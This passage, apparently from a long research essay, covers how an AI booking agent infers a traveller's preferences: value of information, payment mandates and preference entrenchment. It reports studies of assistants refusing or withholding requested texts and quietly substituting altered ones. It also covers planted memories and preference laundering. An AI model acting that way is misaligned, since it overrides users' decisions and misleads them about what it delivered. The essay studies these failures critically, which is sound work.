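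*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a much more general framework of this kind, which can estimate a person's goals together with biased beliefs and limits on how much information they process. The framework organises the normative assumptions, but the analyst still has to make them by specifying which parts of the behaviour count as ideal and which to learn from the data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that any list of biases reflects what psychologists know so far, and that an AI system may draw the wrong conclusions if an important one is missing.

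The economist Robert Sugden rejects the idea that a true preference lies hidden beneath a person's errors. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that psychology gives no reason to expect that someone who reasoned without error would have the same preferences in every context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews some of the considerable evidence that people often work out what they prefer only when asked. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, and they may choose one option but rate the other higher.

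If the two trains are alike, Sugden's objection makes little difference, because the traveller doesn't need settled tastes to be better off with an extra €2. It matters much more for StubHub's customers. Blake and colleagues describe a buyer who would pick a $100 ticket if the price included fees. When it doesn't, the buyer picks a better seat listed at $100 and ends up paying $115. The buyer may have been tricked into overspending, or may be glad to have the better seat. If they had no fixed idea of what a good seat was worth to them, there may be no fact for an agent to discover. Sugden prefers to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people. An agent that followed this advice would show the buyer both seats with full prices and let them choose.

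*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong target for an AI assistant, because people construct them from deeper reasons and values and they change with context. On this view, the assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. This approach deals with the late fee most easily. A competent human secretary would buy the €48 ticket without a theory of the traveller's psychology, because secretaries shouldn't waste their employers' money. But the standards of the role can't settle whether this traveller would pay €20 to save an hour. A good secretary would infer that from the traveller's past trips, as the choice model does.

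For routine purchases, these approaches conflict less than you would expect from the arguments for them. All of them except taking the booking at face value lead an agent to the €48 ticket. They lead to different choices when the suspect choice also got the person something they might value.

### Temptation and engagement data

People can also regret choices that they made with full information. The best evidence comes from social media. In an experiment for *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let some of about 2,000 American smartphone users set daily limits on their own use of apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Nobody paid these participants to cut down, but over 12 weeks they used the apps for 22 fewer minutes a day (16% less) than people who couldn't set limits. Someone content with their future choices would have no reason to restrict them. *Digital Addiction* also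 uses a model of habits and temptation to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Unlike the 16% reduction, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show why usage data can't reveal this problem, even to a platform that wants only to make its users happy. In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful one, and only the thoughtful self's satisfaction counts. After each item, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability q. Each item it wants is worth v on average, and the time spent on any item would be worth W elsewhere. With probability p, an item tempts the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one whether or not the thoughtful self wants to stop. As long as the user visits at all, the expected number of items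 per session is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net benefit is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items they watched only because they couldn't stop. The table gives some results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| Chance that an item tempts the user to go on (p) | Chance that the user still wants more (q) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
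|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 0 |

If a platform changes its content and sessions lengthen from two items to three, the benefit to the user may have risen from 4 to 6 or fallen from 4 to 3, and session length can't show which. If the platform keeps making its content more tempting, sessions grow until the user gets no net benefit. Any further increase in temptation makes the user quit, so the data show rising engagement followed by a sudden departure.

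Kleinberg and colleagues note that tempting content may also be more valuable, so it isn't always bad. In their analogy, a party host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad that guests are emptying, but some guests may hope that nobody refills the crisps. The model is theoretical, so it shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. It applies to personal agents as well as platforms. They point out that even a well-meaning browser plug-in that reordered a user's feed would mistake engagement for benefit if the user's activity were its only data.

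### Ways to measure endorsement

The most direct way to find out whether someone endorses a choice is to ask them to review it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people in a laboratory which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had selected. Many changed their choices to fit the rule, which suggests that they regarded the original choices as mistakes. Because each person had selected the rules, the experimenters didn't have to impose a standard.

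An agent could do something similar by showing the traveller some old bookings, with the alternatives and full prices, and asking whether they would choose the same way again. The question itself may suggest that something was wrong, and people may change their answer to seem thrifty or consistent. The agent can test for this by including bookings it has no reason to think were mistakes. If the traveller revises those just as often, the revisions are weak evidence of mistakes.

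Bernheim and Rangel raise the deeper objection that a choice between one's own earlier choices is just another choice, made under its own conditions. Treating it as decisive is an arbitrary judgement, and any further choice used to justify that judgement would itself need justifying, without end. The agent should therefore weigh the traveller's review as evidence of endorsement, along with the other evidence.

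An agent can often observe regret and returns without asking. But people may keep a purchase they don't endorse. If cancelling a ticket costs €15, a traveller who would gain €10 by switching trains will keep the ticket they have. Inertia, discussed earlier, also stops people from returning things they don't want. Regret can reflect bad luck. A traveller whose cheap train broke down may wish they had taken the other one, even though the cheap train was the sensible choice when they booked. An agent can partly avoid this problem by asking about regret after the booking but before the trip.

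Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users how much time they wanted to spend and compare that with the time they spent. In the table's third row, the user wanted two items and watched three. They also warn against trying to eliminate this kind of regret, since a person who never opens the app has none. Satisfaction surveys can also help. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching.

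Choices made in advance can show what people want when temptation is far away. For decisions about addictive drugs, Bernheim and Rangel would rely on choices made when no drug-related cues were present, including commitments made beforehand. But earlier choices aren't always wiser. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that if a person's preferences changed because they gave in to temptation, the earlier preferences seem the better standard, but if they changed because of new circumstances, such as illness or parenthood, the later ones do.

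Suppose the traveller plans on Sunday to take the slow train home on Friday, but on Friday they pay €20 more for the fast one. They may have been impulsive, or they may have had an exhausting week that they couldn't have foreseen. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, while others trust the later one because a person can properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. The pattern of choices can't settle this disagreement. An agent has much better evidence if the traveller said that the earlier choice should bind them, for example by writing, "Don't let me upgrade on Friday, however tired I say I am."

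The remaining method is to present the options as clearly as possible and see what the person picks. For the traveller, this means showing full prices from the start, giving journey times in the same units and allowing enough time to compare. It can also mean correcting factual errors, such as when the traveller avoids company Y because they wrongly believe its trains are usually late. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports earlier research in which students' educational preferences changed after researchers corrected the mistaken beliefs behind them. It proposes that an AI system should at least not make such errors worse, and may help reduce them where there is reliable evidence.

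No presentation is neutral. A list sorted by price draws attention to price, and a column for carbon emissions draws attention to emissions. A designer who thinks people should care more about one of these can keep changing the page in the name of clarity until they do. The best safeguard is to vary the order and format. If the traveller picks the same train from several reasonable layouts, the agent can be fairly confident that the layout didn't determine the choice. If the choice keeps changing with the layout, the traveller may have no settled preference, as in the cases Sugden describes.

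### Giving suspect choices less weight

Once an agent has reason to doubt a choice, it can reduce that choice's influence on the estimates. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for the human judgements used to train language models. They have another language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a judgement, and then replace the fixed rationality parameter β with

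β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

where c is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. A judgement with a high D gets a β near zero and hardly affects training.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger 29 known biases. They simulated human judges who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these judgements with β fixed at 1 gave the right answer 1.8% of the time. With the adjusted β, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. The result depended on how well the model recognised each bias. The method improved the score by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

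This works because the questions had right answers, which Horter and colleagues also used to choose c and k, but there is no right answer to check a traveller's tastes against. They also judge bias by the answer a person chose, so that they can keep the judgements of people who avoided the bias. If an agent did the same with matters of taste, it would give less weight to the choices its designer disapproved of. Suppose it suspects that booking the €60 train is extravagant, and gives every such booking half weight. The traveller still takes that train 55% of the time, but the agent's estimate of what an hour is worth to them falls from €24 to €10. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. They reply that they reinterpret judgements only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less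 rationally. That is a reasonable defence for problems in probability, but there is no comparable research on how much a person ought to pay to save an hour.

The agent should therefore base the weight on the conditions of a choice and ignore which option the person picked. If it gives half weight to all bookings made in a rush, and rushing doesn't favour either train, the estimate stays at €24 but becomes less certain. The agent should also treat errors in either direction the same way, so if it gives less weight to bookings with a surprise fee, it should do the same for bookings with a surprise discount.

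If a condition pushes choices in one direction, giving those choices less weight reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, where half of the traveller's bookings had late fees, an hour appeared to be worth €34. Giving those bookings half weight lowers the figure to €28, and discarding them lowers it to €24. Entering the listed prices also gives €24 and keeps all the bookings. It is therefore better for the agent to correct the record where possible, and to discount or discard a booking only when it can't find out what the traveller saw.

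Before calling a choice a mistake, the agent should check whether the traveller chooses differently when the options are presented clearly. Bernheim and Rangel also recommend checking how much a conclusion depends on which choices the analyst excludes. If the agent would recommend the same train whether or not it counts the suspect bookings, it doesn't need to decide whether they were mistakes. If nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as may happen with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest relying on the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. That would go much too far for an ordinary traveller. Someone who keeps paying for better seats when every fee is clearly shown probably likes better seats, and the agent should keep booking them.

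## Deciding when to act, when to ask, and when an instruction overrules the record

Even an agent that has estimated the traveller's tastes well will sometimes be unsure which train suits them on a particular day. It can book one anyway or ask first, but asking takes the traveller's time.

Suppose the choice is again between train A (€40, 150 minutes) and train B (€60, 90 minutes). The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the traveller has a busy Thursday, in which case saving an hour is worth €30 to them. Otherwise they plan to work on the train, and saving an hour is worth €5. Since B saves an hour for an extra €20, it is worth €10 more than A with probability 0.7 and €15 less with probability 0.3.

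### What a question is worth

If the agent books B without asking, the traveller's average gain over train A is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = €2.50.

If the agent knew which case applied, it would book B in the first and A in the second, for an average gain of 0.7 × 10 = €7. That is €4.50 more than it can expect to gain without asking. This €4.50 is the value of the information, and the agent should ask only if the question costs the traveller less. At €24 an hour, €4.50 is about 11 minutes of the traveller's time, so a one-minute question is well worth asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this way of valuing information to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

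The €4.50 is an upper limit, because the traveller's answer may be wrong. On Monday, they may not know whether they will want to work on Thursday's train. If their answers are right 90% of the time, the question is worth €3.35. If their answers are right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because even after the answer "A" there would be a 61% chance that B was better, and the agent would still book B.

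Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. Suppose the agent also has no idea whether the traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat, and the right seat is worth €1 to them. By the usual measure, entropy, the agent is more uncertain about the seat (1 bit) than about the train (0.88 bits). An agent that simply tried to reduce its uncertainty would ask about the seat first, even though asking about it is worth only 50 cents.

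By the same arithmetic, the most likely choice isn't always the best booking. Booking B loses the traveller €15 if it's the wrong train and gains €10 if it's the right one, so the agent should book B without asking only if the chance that B is better exceeds 15/25, or 60%. At 55%, B is still more likely to be the better train, but booking it would lose the traveller €1.25 on average. This conflict arises when the agent is unsure which of several sets of tastes applies today and a mistake in one direction costs more than a mistake in the other. It can't arise in a plain logit model with known coefficients, because the option with the highest utility is also the one the person is most likely to choose.

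### Stakes, refunds and doubtful models

Suppose answering a question costs the traveller €2, including the interruption, and the answer is always right. The table shows how the value of asking changes with the amounts at stake.

| Gain if B is better, loss if it is worse | Value of asking at 70% | Ask when the chance that B is better lies between |
|---|---|---|
| €1, €1.50 | €0.45 | never |
| €10, €15 | €4.50 | 20% and 87% |
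| €100, €150 | €45 | 2% and 99% |

An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%, will ask too often about small purchases and too rarely about large ones.

An agent has less need to ask when the traveller can change the booking. If the traveller always notices a wrong booking and can swap B for A at a cost of €3 in fees and time, booking B at once is worth 7 − 0.3 × 3 = €6.10 on average. Asking first can add at most 90 cents, so the agent should book and tell the traveller what it bought. But people often leave a bad default in place, as the employees Handel studied did with their health plans. If the traveller notices only half of the wrong bookings, asking is worth €2.70, and the agent should ask.

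An overconfident model makes an agent ask too little. When the agent is 95% sure that B is better, a question seems worth only 75 cents. If B is better in only 80% of such cases, the question is worth €3. The agent can correct for this by comparing its past forecasts with what happened, as described earlier for unfamiliar purchases. It is harder to correct for possibilities the model leaves out. For example, the traveller may be bringing a bicycle. Neither of the agent's two explanations allows for that, and asking how busy the traveller is won't reveal it. For an unfamiliar kind of trip, the agent should ask more readily than the formula suggests, and sometimes ask an open question, such as "Is anything different this time?"

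A question can also go unanswered. If there is a 5% chance that the traveller doesn't reply before the trains sell out, and missing the meeting would cost them €100, the delay adds €5 to the expected cost of asking, which is more than the answer is worth. The agent can avoid most of this cost by writing, "I'll book B at six unless you'd rather have A."

### Tests of agents that weigh the cost of asking

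Language models can estimate the quantities in this calculation, though not always well. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how likely each possible user intent was and how much each question would improve the final decision. The agent asked a question only when the estimated improvement exceeded a fixed penalty per question. In one task, much like the traveller's, the agent saw a user's choices in five rounds of flights, could ask questions, and then had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer.

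Across this and other tasks, the method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 settings, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives to each setting. One alternative asked a fixed number of questions, and another asked until the model was confident enough. The method also asked more questions when the stakes were higher. With the same penalty per question, it asked more when a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10 points than when correctly guessing an animal was worth 1.

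The agent did badly when each question carried a large penalty. In a game that mixed the animals with the diagnoses, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, when it could have scored zero by asking nothing. It must have overestimated what the answers would be worth. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for diagnoses, where the stakes were highest, than for animals, which made the agent's calculations less reliable there too.

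Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, added the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it acts. They tested several methods on ambiguous questions, such as a query with a different answer for each year. When users could correct a wrong answer, the agent that weighed the value of information asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose with every other method. When corrections weren't possible, a version that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked more questions.

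In a second test, an agent cooked meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The agent that weighed the value of information met 56% of preferences for users it had no examples of. A model trained to ask good questions met about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to play the users in both tests, and these simulated users don't get tired of questions or ignore them. The results support the decision rule, but they don't measure how much an interruption burdens a real person.

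More reasoning was not a substitute for the calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had ordinary reasoning models reason more about the ambiguous questions, the models asked for clarification less often. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer without checking whether they had understood the question.

### What an instruction settles

So far, the traveller has left the choice open. If they write "Book train A", the agent can make a serious mistake by treating the message as just one more piece of evidence about their tastes.

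Suppose the record makes the agent 98% sure that the traveller would be better off with B, and the agent assumes that people name the wrong train 5% of the time. After reading the message, it compares 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 for B with 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 for A. It concludes that there is still a 72% chance that the traveller really wants B, and books it.

The agent's error is in treating the traveller's decision as merely evidence of what they want, not in using Bayes' rule. The traveller is entitled to take train A, even if a model predicts that they would normally take B and even if B would suit them better. An agent that followed the record over the instruction would also be hardest to instruct when the traveller departs from habit, which is when they most need instructions to work. A clear instruction about the present purchase should therefore settle whatever it covers.

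The record still helps the agent interpret what an instruction leaves open. The agent can't follow "Book the usual" without it. If the traveller asks for "the early train" and there are two, past bookings may show which one they mean. If they ask for the cheapest train, the agent can use the record to choose between two at the same fare, and to warn them if the cheapest has three changes and they have never accepted more than one. If train A has sold out, the agent can use the record to find a substitute, but it should tell the traveller about the change before buying.

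An instruction such as "First class on Thursday" overrules the traveller's past choices because it is a decision about a particular trip. "I value comfort" in a profile describes a general taste, so the agent can reasonably weigh it against what the traveller does.

### When assistants take the side of the past

Current assistants don't reliably respect this distinction. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested what six language models do when a user changes course. Each model talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. In one version the executive stood by the decision, in another they wavered but kept returning to it, and in a third they came to regret it. The executive then reversed direction without explanation. In the first two versions, they asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In the third, they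 asked for an announcement of an external search that ruled out Alex's return.

Yang ran each version 15 times per model, for 270 runs in all. The table shows how often each model delivered the requested text and how many of the delivered texts contained changes the user hadn't asked for.

| Model | Delivered the text | Delivered texts with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 |
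| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

Yang also gave five of the models (all but Gemini) the same requests with no earlier conversation, and they delivered the text all 130 times, so the requests alone did not cause the resistance. With a history, Claude usually withheld the text until the user explained or reconsidered. Kimi delivered it more than half the time and usually refused outright when it didn't. Claude resisted in both directions, but Kimi and GLM resisted mainly when the user wanted Alex back, so their behaviour depended on the decision itself as well as the history.

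Of the 197 texts the models delivered, 71 (36%) contained unrequested changes. Most of these added an apology or softened the tone but left the decision intact. In a second scenario, a founder discussed taking a company public, decided against it and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. They withheld it in 45, and in the other 36 they wrote one that announced only a pause or delay.

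A model can give an opinion based on the past without acting on it. When the executive in the first scenario invited the models' opinions, 268 of 270 responses gave one based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 had already delivered every text by then.

Some of the resistance is understandable. A human assistant who had spent ten rounds hearing why Alex had to go might also ask what had changed, especially since the executive gave no explanation. But asking a question, withholding the work and quietly changing it are three different responses. The histories were also scripted and fitted into one conversation, so the figures don't measure how often this happens to people who have used an assistant for months.

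Yang then tested how people respond to such interventions. In an online experiment, 360 Americans managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. With an assistant's help, each wrote a letter urging others to invest. After the lead investor pulled out most of their money, the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant responded in one of six ways.

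When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter, 53 of 60 people sent it. When it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, 52 of 60 sent a letter. Of those 52, 45 sent the suspension letter, and only seven got and sent a cancellation letter. A measure of completed tasks would hardly distinguish the two assistants. Participants didn't distinguish them either, since they rated both as about equally unlikely to question their decision.

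When the assistant openly argued or challenged the decision, between 47% and 60% of people sent a letter, compared with 88% when it simply obeyed, but every letter they sent was a cancellation. Even asking whether the person wanted to hear its view first reduced the share to 61%. Developers who count only the seconds it takes to answer a question will miss this drawback of asking.

The substitution result probably overstates what would happen with a real assistant. The assistant's responses were all scripted. Participants could send the letter, hold it or request changes, but they couldn't edit it themselves, and only a request about its substance produced a cancellation letter. Many participants also weren't firmly committed to cancelling, since 43% of those with the obedient assistant said at the end that they preferred suspension. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said the same.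 The other 11 still wanted to cancel, which is the clearest evidence of harm. Yang asked only after people had sent the letter, so nobody can tell who had noticed the change. The money was also imaginary, and people may read a letter more carefully when their own savings depend on it.

A booking agent's equivalent of the substituted letter would be to buy train B when the traveller asked for train A, then send a confirmation that reads "Your train is booked." If the agent plans to depart from the request in any way that matters, it should tell the traveller outside the ticket itself and get approval before paying.

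### When the record may push back

There are good reasons to let history resist an instruction in some cases, but each needs its own authorisation.

A person may have told the agent in advance to hold them to a rule. Yang collected public reports of assistants resisting their users. In one, a programmer who wanted to learn had told the assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When they later asked for a complete class, it refused, and they were delighted. The traveller who wrote "Don't let me upgrade on Friday, however tired I say I am" has also given the agent permission to refuse a later request.

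The agent's authority comes from the traveller's rule, so the agent must not invent one. Ten regretted upgrades are evidence that the traveller might like such a rule, and the agent can suggest it but not impose it. The traveller should also decide when the rule ends and how to lift it early. If cancelling takes a day's notice, the traveller can't drop the rule on impulse on a tired Friday evening, but can still change their mind for good.

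The second case is a likely slip. Suppose the traveller asks for a ticket on 12 March, but their calendar shows the meeting on the 21st. If 20% of similar mismatches are mistakes, and a ticket for the wrong day wastes €60, the expected loss is €12. A one-minute check costs about 40 cents. The agent needs no permission to check beyond the traveller's general wish for a competent assistant, because checking leaves the decision with them. It would need explicit permission to change the date without asking. Once the traveller has confirmed the 12th, the agent should book it and not raise the matter again.

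Someone may also be impersonating the traveller. If a message from a new device asks for five first-class tickets in other people's names, the record is evidence about whether the traveller sent it. The agent can hold the order if the traveller or the terms of their payment account authorise security checks. That permission covers only the sender's identity, so if the traveller proves that they sent the message, the agent should buy the tickets, however unusual they are.

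*CAPTURE* (2026) deals with the related problem of telling a real change of preference from a memory that an attacker has planted. It proves that an agent should ask when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the chance that the answer is wrong plus a penalty for asking. (The penalty is measured in wrong decisions, so a question a tenth as bad as a mistake has a penalty of 0.1.) The proof assumes that answers are equally reliable whether the preference changed or an attacker planted the memory. An impostor who always replies "Yes, it's really me" breaks that assumption. The agent should therefore check through a channel that the impostor is unlikely to control, such as the traveller's banking app.

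### Recording permission instead of inferring it

Payment companies are building systems in which the user states what an agent may buy, so nobody has to infer it. One reason is that many people don't yet trust agents with their money. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

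The most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which originated at Google. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among the protocol's principles. The user approves mandates, digitally signed records of what the agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase and price. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign an open mandate that sets conditions such as the permitted sellers, acceptable items and budget. The agent must first repeat back what it believes it should buy. When it finds a match, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase, and the seller checks it against the user's conditions. A seller who isn't sure what the user wanted can require the user to come back and confirm.

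AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do this checking and forbids any language model from running the screen on which the user gives consent. An open mandate should also expire as soon as the task allows. In a later dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what the agent bought.

A mandate sets what the agent may buy, and a choice model predicts which of the permitted options the traveller would prefer. Suppose the traveller signs an open mandate for one seat on train A or train B on Thursday, for at most €60. The agent can use the choice model to pick between the two trains, but it can't buy B at €65, even if the model predicts with near certainty that the traveller would pay. The mandate also limits the harm from a wrong prediction, because the traveller has already ruled out the worst mistakes.

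But a mandate proves only that the user gave permission. If the traveller signs a mandate for "any train up to €100", a €95 ticket on a train they would hate complies with it. The agent also drafts the mandate, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. If the agent misreads the request, the user has to notice the error on the approval screen. Yang's participants often sent a letter that said the wrong thing, though a train, a date and a price limit are easier to check than a page of prose. Some wishes are also hard to write as conditions. AP2 has built-in conditions for sellers and lists of items, so "arrive before ten" would need either a list of suitable trains or a new type of condition.

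Spending permission that lasts for months also needs a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of someone who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase may look acceptable to the shop, even when the last one takes the total over the limit. In September 2026, EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards for EMV payment cards, published a draft framework for a shared service that would track such permissions before, during and after a purchase.

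Mastercard has also released a standard that links a consumer's identity, their instructions and the result in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops authentication standards, is drawing on both that standard and AP2 to write common specifications.

An agent could avoid almost all inference by asking the user to approve every purchase, but this can lose some of the benefit of using an agent. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI system that gave advice, commented on their proposals or traded for them. While 44% of participants preferred the adviser and 19% preferred the system that traded for them, only access to that system significantly increased the groups' total gains.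 With the other two, people often changed or ignored good suggestions.

That result doesn't justify leaving the traveller out of the decision. Zhu and colleagues assigned each player a value for every colour of chip, so the AI system didn't have to guess what anyone wanted, as a booking agent does. For routine trips, the agent can buy within a narrow mandate and give the traveller a few hours to cancel, so the traveller can undo mistakes without having to approve every booking. For a non-refundable €900 flight, it should show the traveller the exact itinerary and wait for approval.

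## Stopping the agent from entrenching old preferences

Once an agent books a traveller's routine trips, most new entries in the record are the agent's own choices. Suppose the agent puts a weight of 0.80 on the traveller valuing an hour at €24 and 0.20 on €12. Train B (€60, 90 minutes) is then worth €1.60 more on average than train A (€40, 150 minutes), so the agent books B. If it counts that booking as the traveller's choice, Bayes' rule raises the weight on €24, and the agent books B again with more confidence. After ten trips the weight is 0.99, although the traveller made none of the choices. It would now take 16 bookings of A in a row by the traveller to make €12 the more probable value, up from five before those trips.

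The traveller is also less likely to make those bookings. They no longer open the timetable, so they don't notice a lower fare on A or a new train at a better time. The agent therefore stops getting evidence that could correct it just as it becomes most certain.

The loop also exaggerates the traveller's original preference. This traveller would take B on 55% of trips, but an agent that always books the better train takes B every time. Suppose the record contains 40 bookings by the traveller, 22 of them on B, and 40 by the agent, all on B. If the price coefficient is already known, a logit model fitted to all 80 bookings puts the value of an hour at about €45 instead of €24. The agent will then pay €40 extra for a train that saves an hour, which is more than the hour is worth to this traveller.

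Recommendation systems have the same problem. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) examines systems that learn from choices that earlier systems influenced. In its simulations, users' behaviour became more alike with each cycle, and the effect was greatest among the users the system served worst.

### A stale model, a person held in place and a planted preference

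Entrenchment can mean three things. The simplest is a stale model. Suppose the traveller gets a job that lets them work on trains, so an hour saved is now worth only €12 to them. If the agent keeps booking B, it wastes €8 a trip. The updating methods described earlier can fix this if the agent still sees some choices the traveller made.

An agent can also keep a person's preferences from changing. The traveller might discover that they like working on the slow train if they rode it, but the agent never books it. Their value of an hour stays at €24, so the agent's estimate remains correct and checking its predictions would reveal no fault. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for personalised systems but warns that a system that satisfies current preferences too well may remove the friction that makes people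 reconsider them.

Finally, an agent can preserve a preference that someone else planted. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes how an assistant can store a sentence from a web page as the user's own preference, without its source, and later apply it to unrelated questions. A seller could use this to make an agent "remember" that the traveller likes company X. Gârbacea describes a slower process, "preference laundering", in which a system shifts what users want towards its own commercial or political ends. The users' later choices are then sincere, so the record of those choices doesn't reveal the influence.

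### A person, an agent and a moving target

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how an agent can slow a person's adaptation to new conditions. V stands for the person's values and M for the agent's estimate of them. E is the set of values that would serve the person best in their present environment. At each step, for a single person and agent:

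change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The person learns from experience at rate w, which pulls V towards E. The agent updates its estimate at rate λ and pulls the person towards that estimate with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures the agent's influence on the person. In their model, α doesn't affect how faithfully the agent carries out the tasks people give it.

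Suppose E moves by a constant amount v per step. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The agent keeps up only if λ times its distance from the person equals v, so that distance is v/λ. The person keeps up only if the pull of the environment, minus the agent's pull backwards, also equals v. This gives

person's distance from E = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

The table shows the results for w = 0.05, in multiples of v.

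| Agent's influence (α) | Agent's update rate (λ) | Person's lag behind E | Agent's lag behind E | Gap between person and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 130 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 26 | 2 |

Suppose that, as circumstances change, the value of time that would serve the traveller best falls by €0.10 an hour with each trip. Without any influence from the agent, the traveller's own valuation is €2 an hour out of date. An influence of 0.1 increases this gap to €4, and faster updating reduces it to €2.40.

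People might not notice, because at an update rate of 0.1 the agent's estimate is €1 away from the traveller's own valuation however strong the agent's influence (last column). In the model, people decide how much to use an agent by how well it matches them, so they keep relying on it while they and the agent both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse, because an agent that hides part of the mismatch keeps its users even when its estimate is stale.

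They also simulated 1,000 pairs of people and agents. After a sudden large change in the environment, people with weakly influential agents (α = 0.1) adapted quickly, but those with strongly influential agents (α = 0.5) stayed far from the new optimum and kept using their agents heavily.

The delay can spread to the environment if the environment responds to people. For example, a railway has little reason to run new trains if its passengers' agents keep booking the old ones. If institutions follow people's values at the same rate as people learn (0.05), the environment moves at half the speed of the outside forces driving it when agents have no influence, and at a third of those forces' speed when α and λ are both 0.1.

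### Does the model describe a booking agent?

The most doubtful assumption is that the environment defines the right values. The model treats every delay in following the environment as a loss. But if all the traveller's colleagues start flying first class, the traveller may be better off adapting slowly or not at all. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to older preferences may protect people from the harmful ones.

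The same assumption weakens their proposed remedy, which is to reduce the agent's influence and speed up its updates whenever the person is far from E. If the agent only reduces its influence, its estimate stays at the old values and later pulls the person back toward them. But an agent cannot observe E, and if it knew which values would serve the traveller best, it would hardly need a record of past choices. Tomašev and colleagues say a real system would have to use proxy signals.

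The model also assumes that agents pull people towards their past preferences, so the theorem that more influence always means more error is unsurprising. The cited experiments show that AI systems can change people's views, but not that the change is towards what people used to think. In one, short conversations with an AI moved people away from their old beliefs, reducing belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to pick an AI over a human next time, even if they hadn't chosen the AI at first. That is a shift towards the assistant, but participants made the second choice immediately afterwards, so it may not last.

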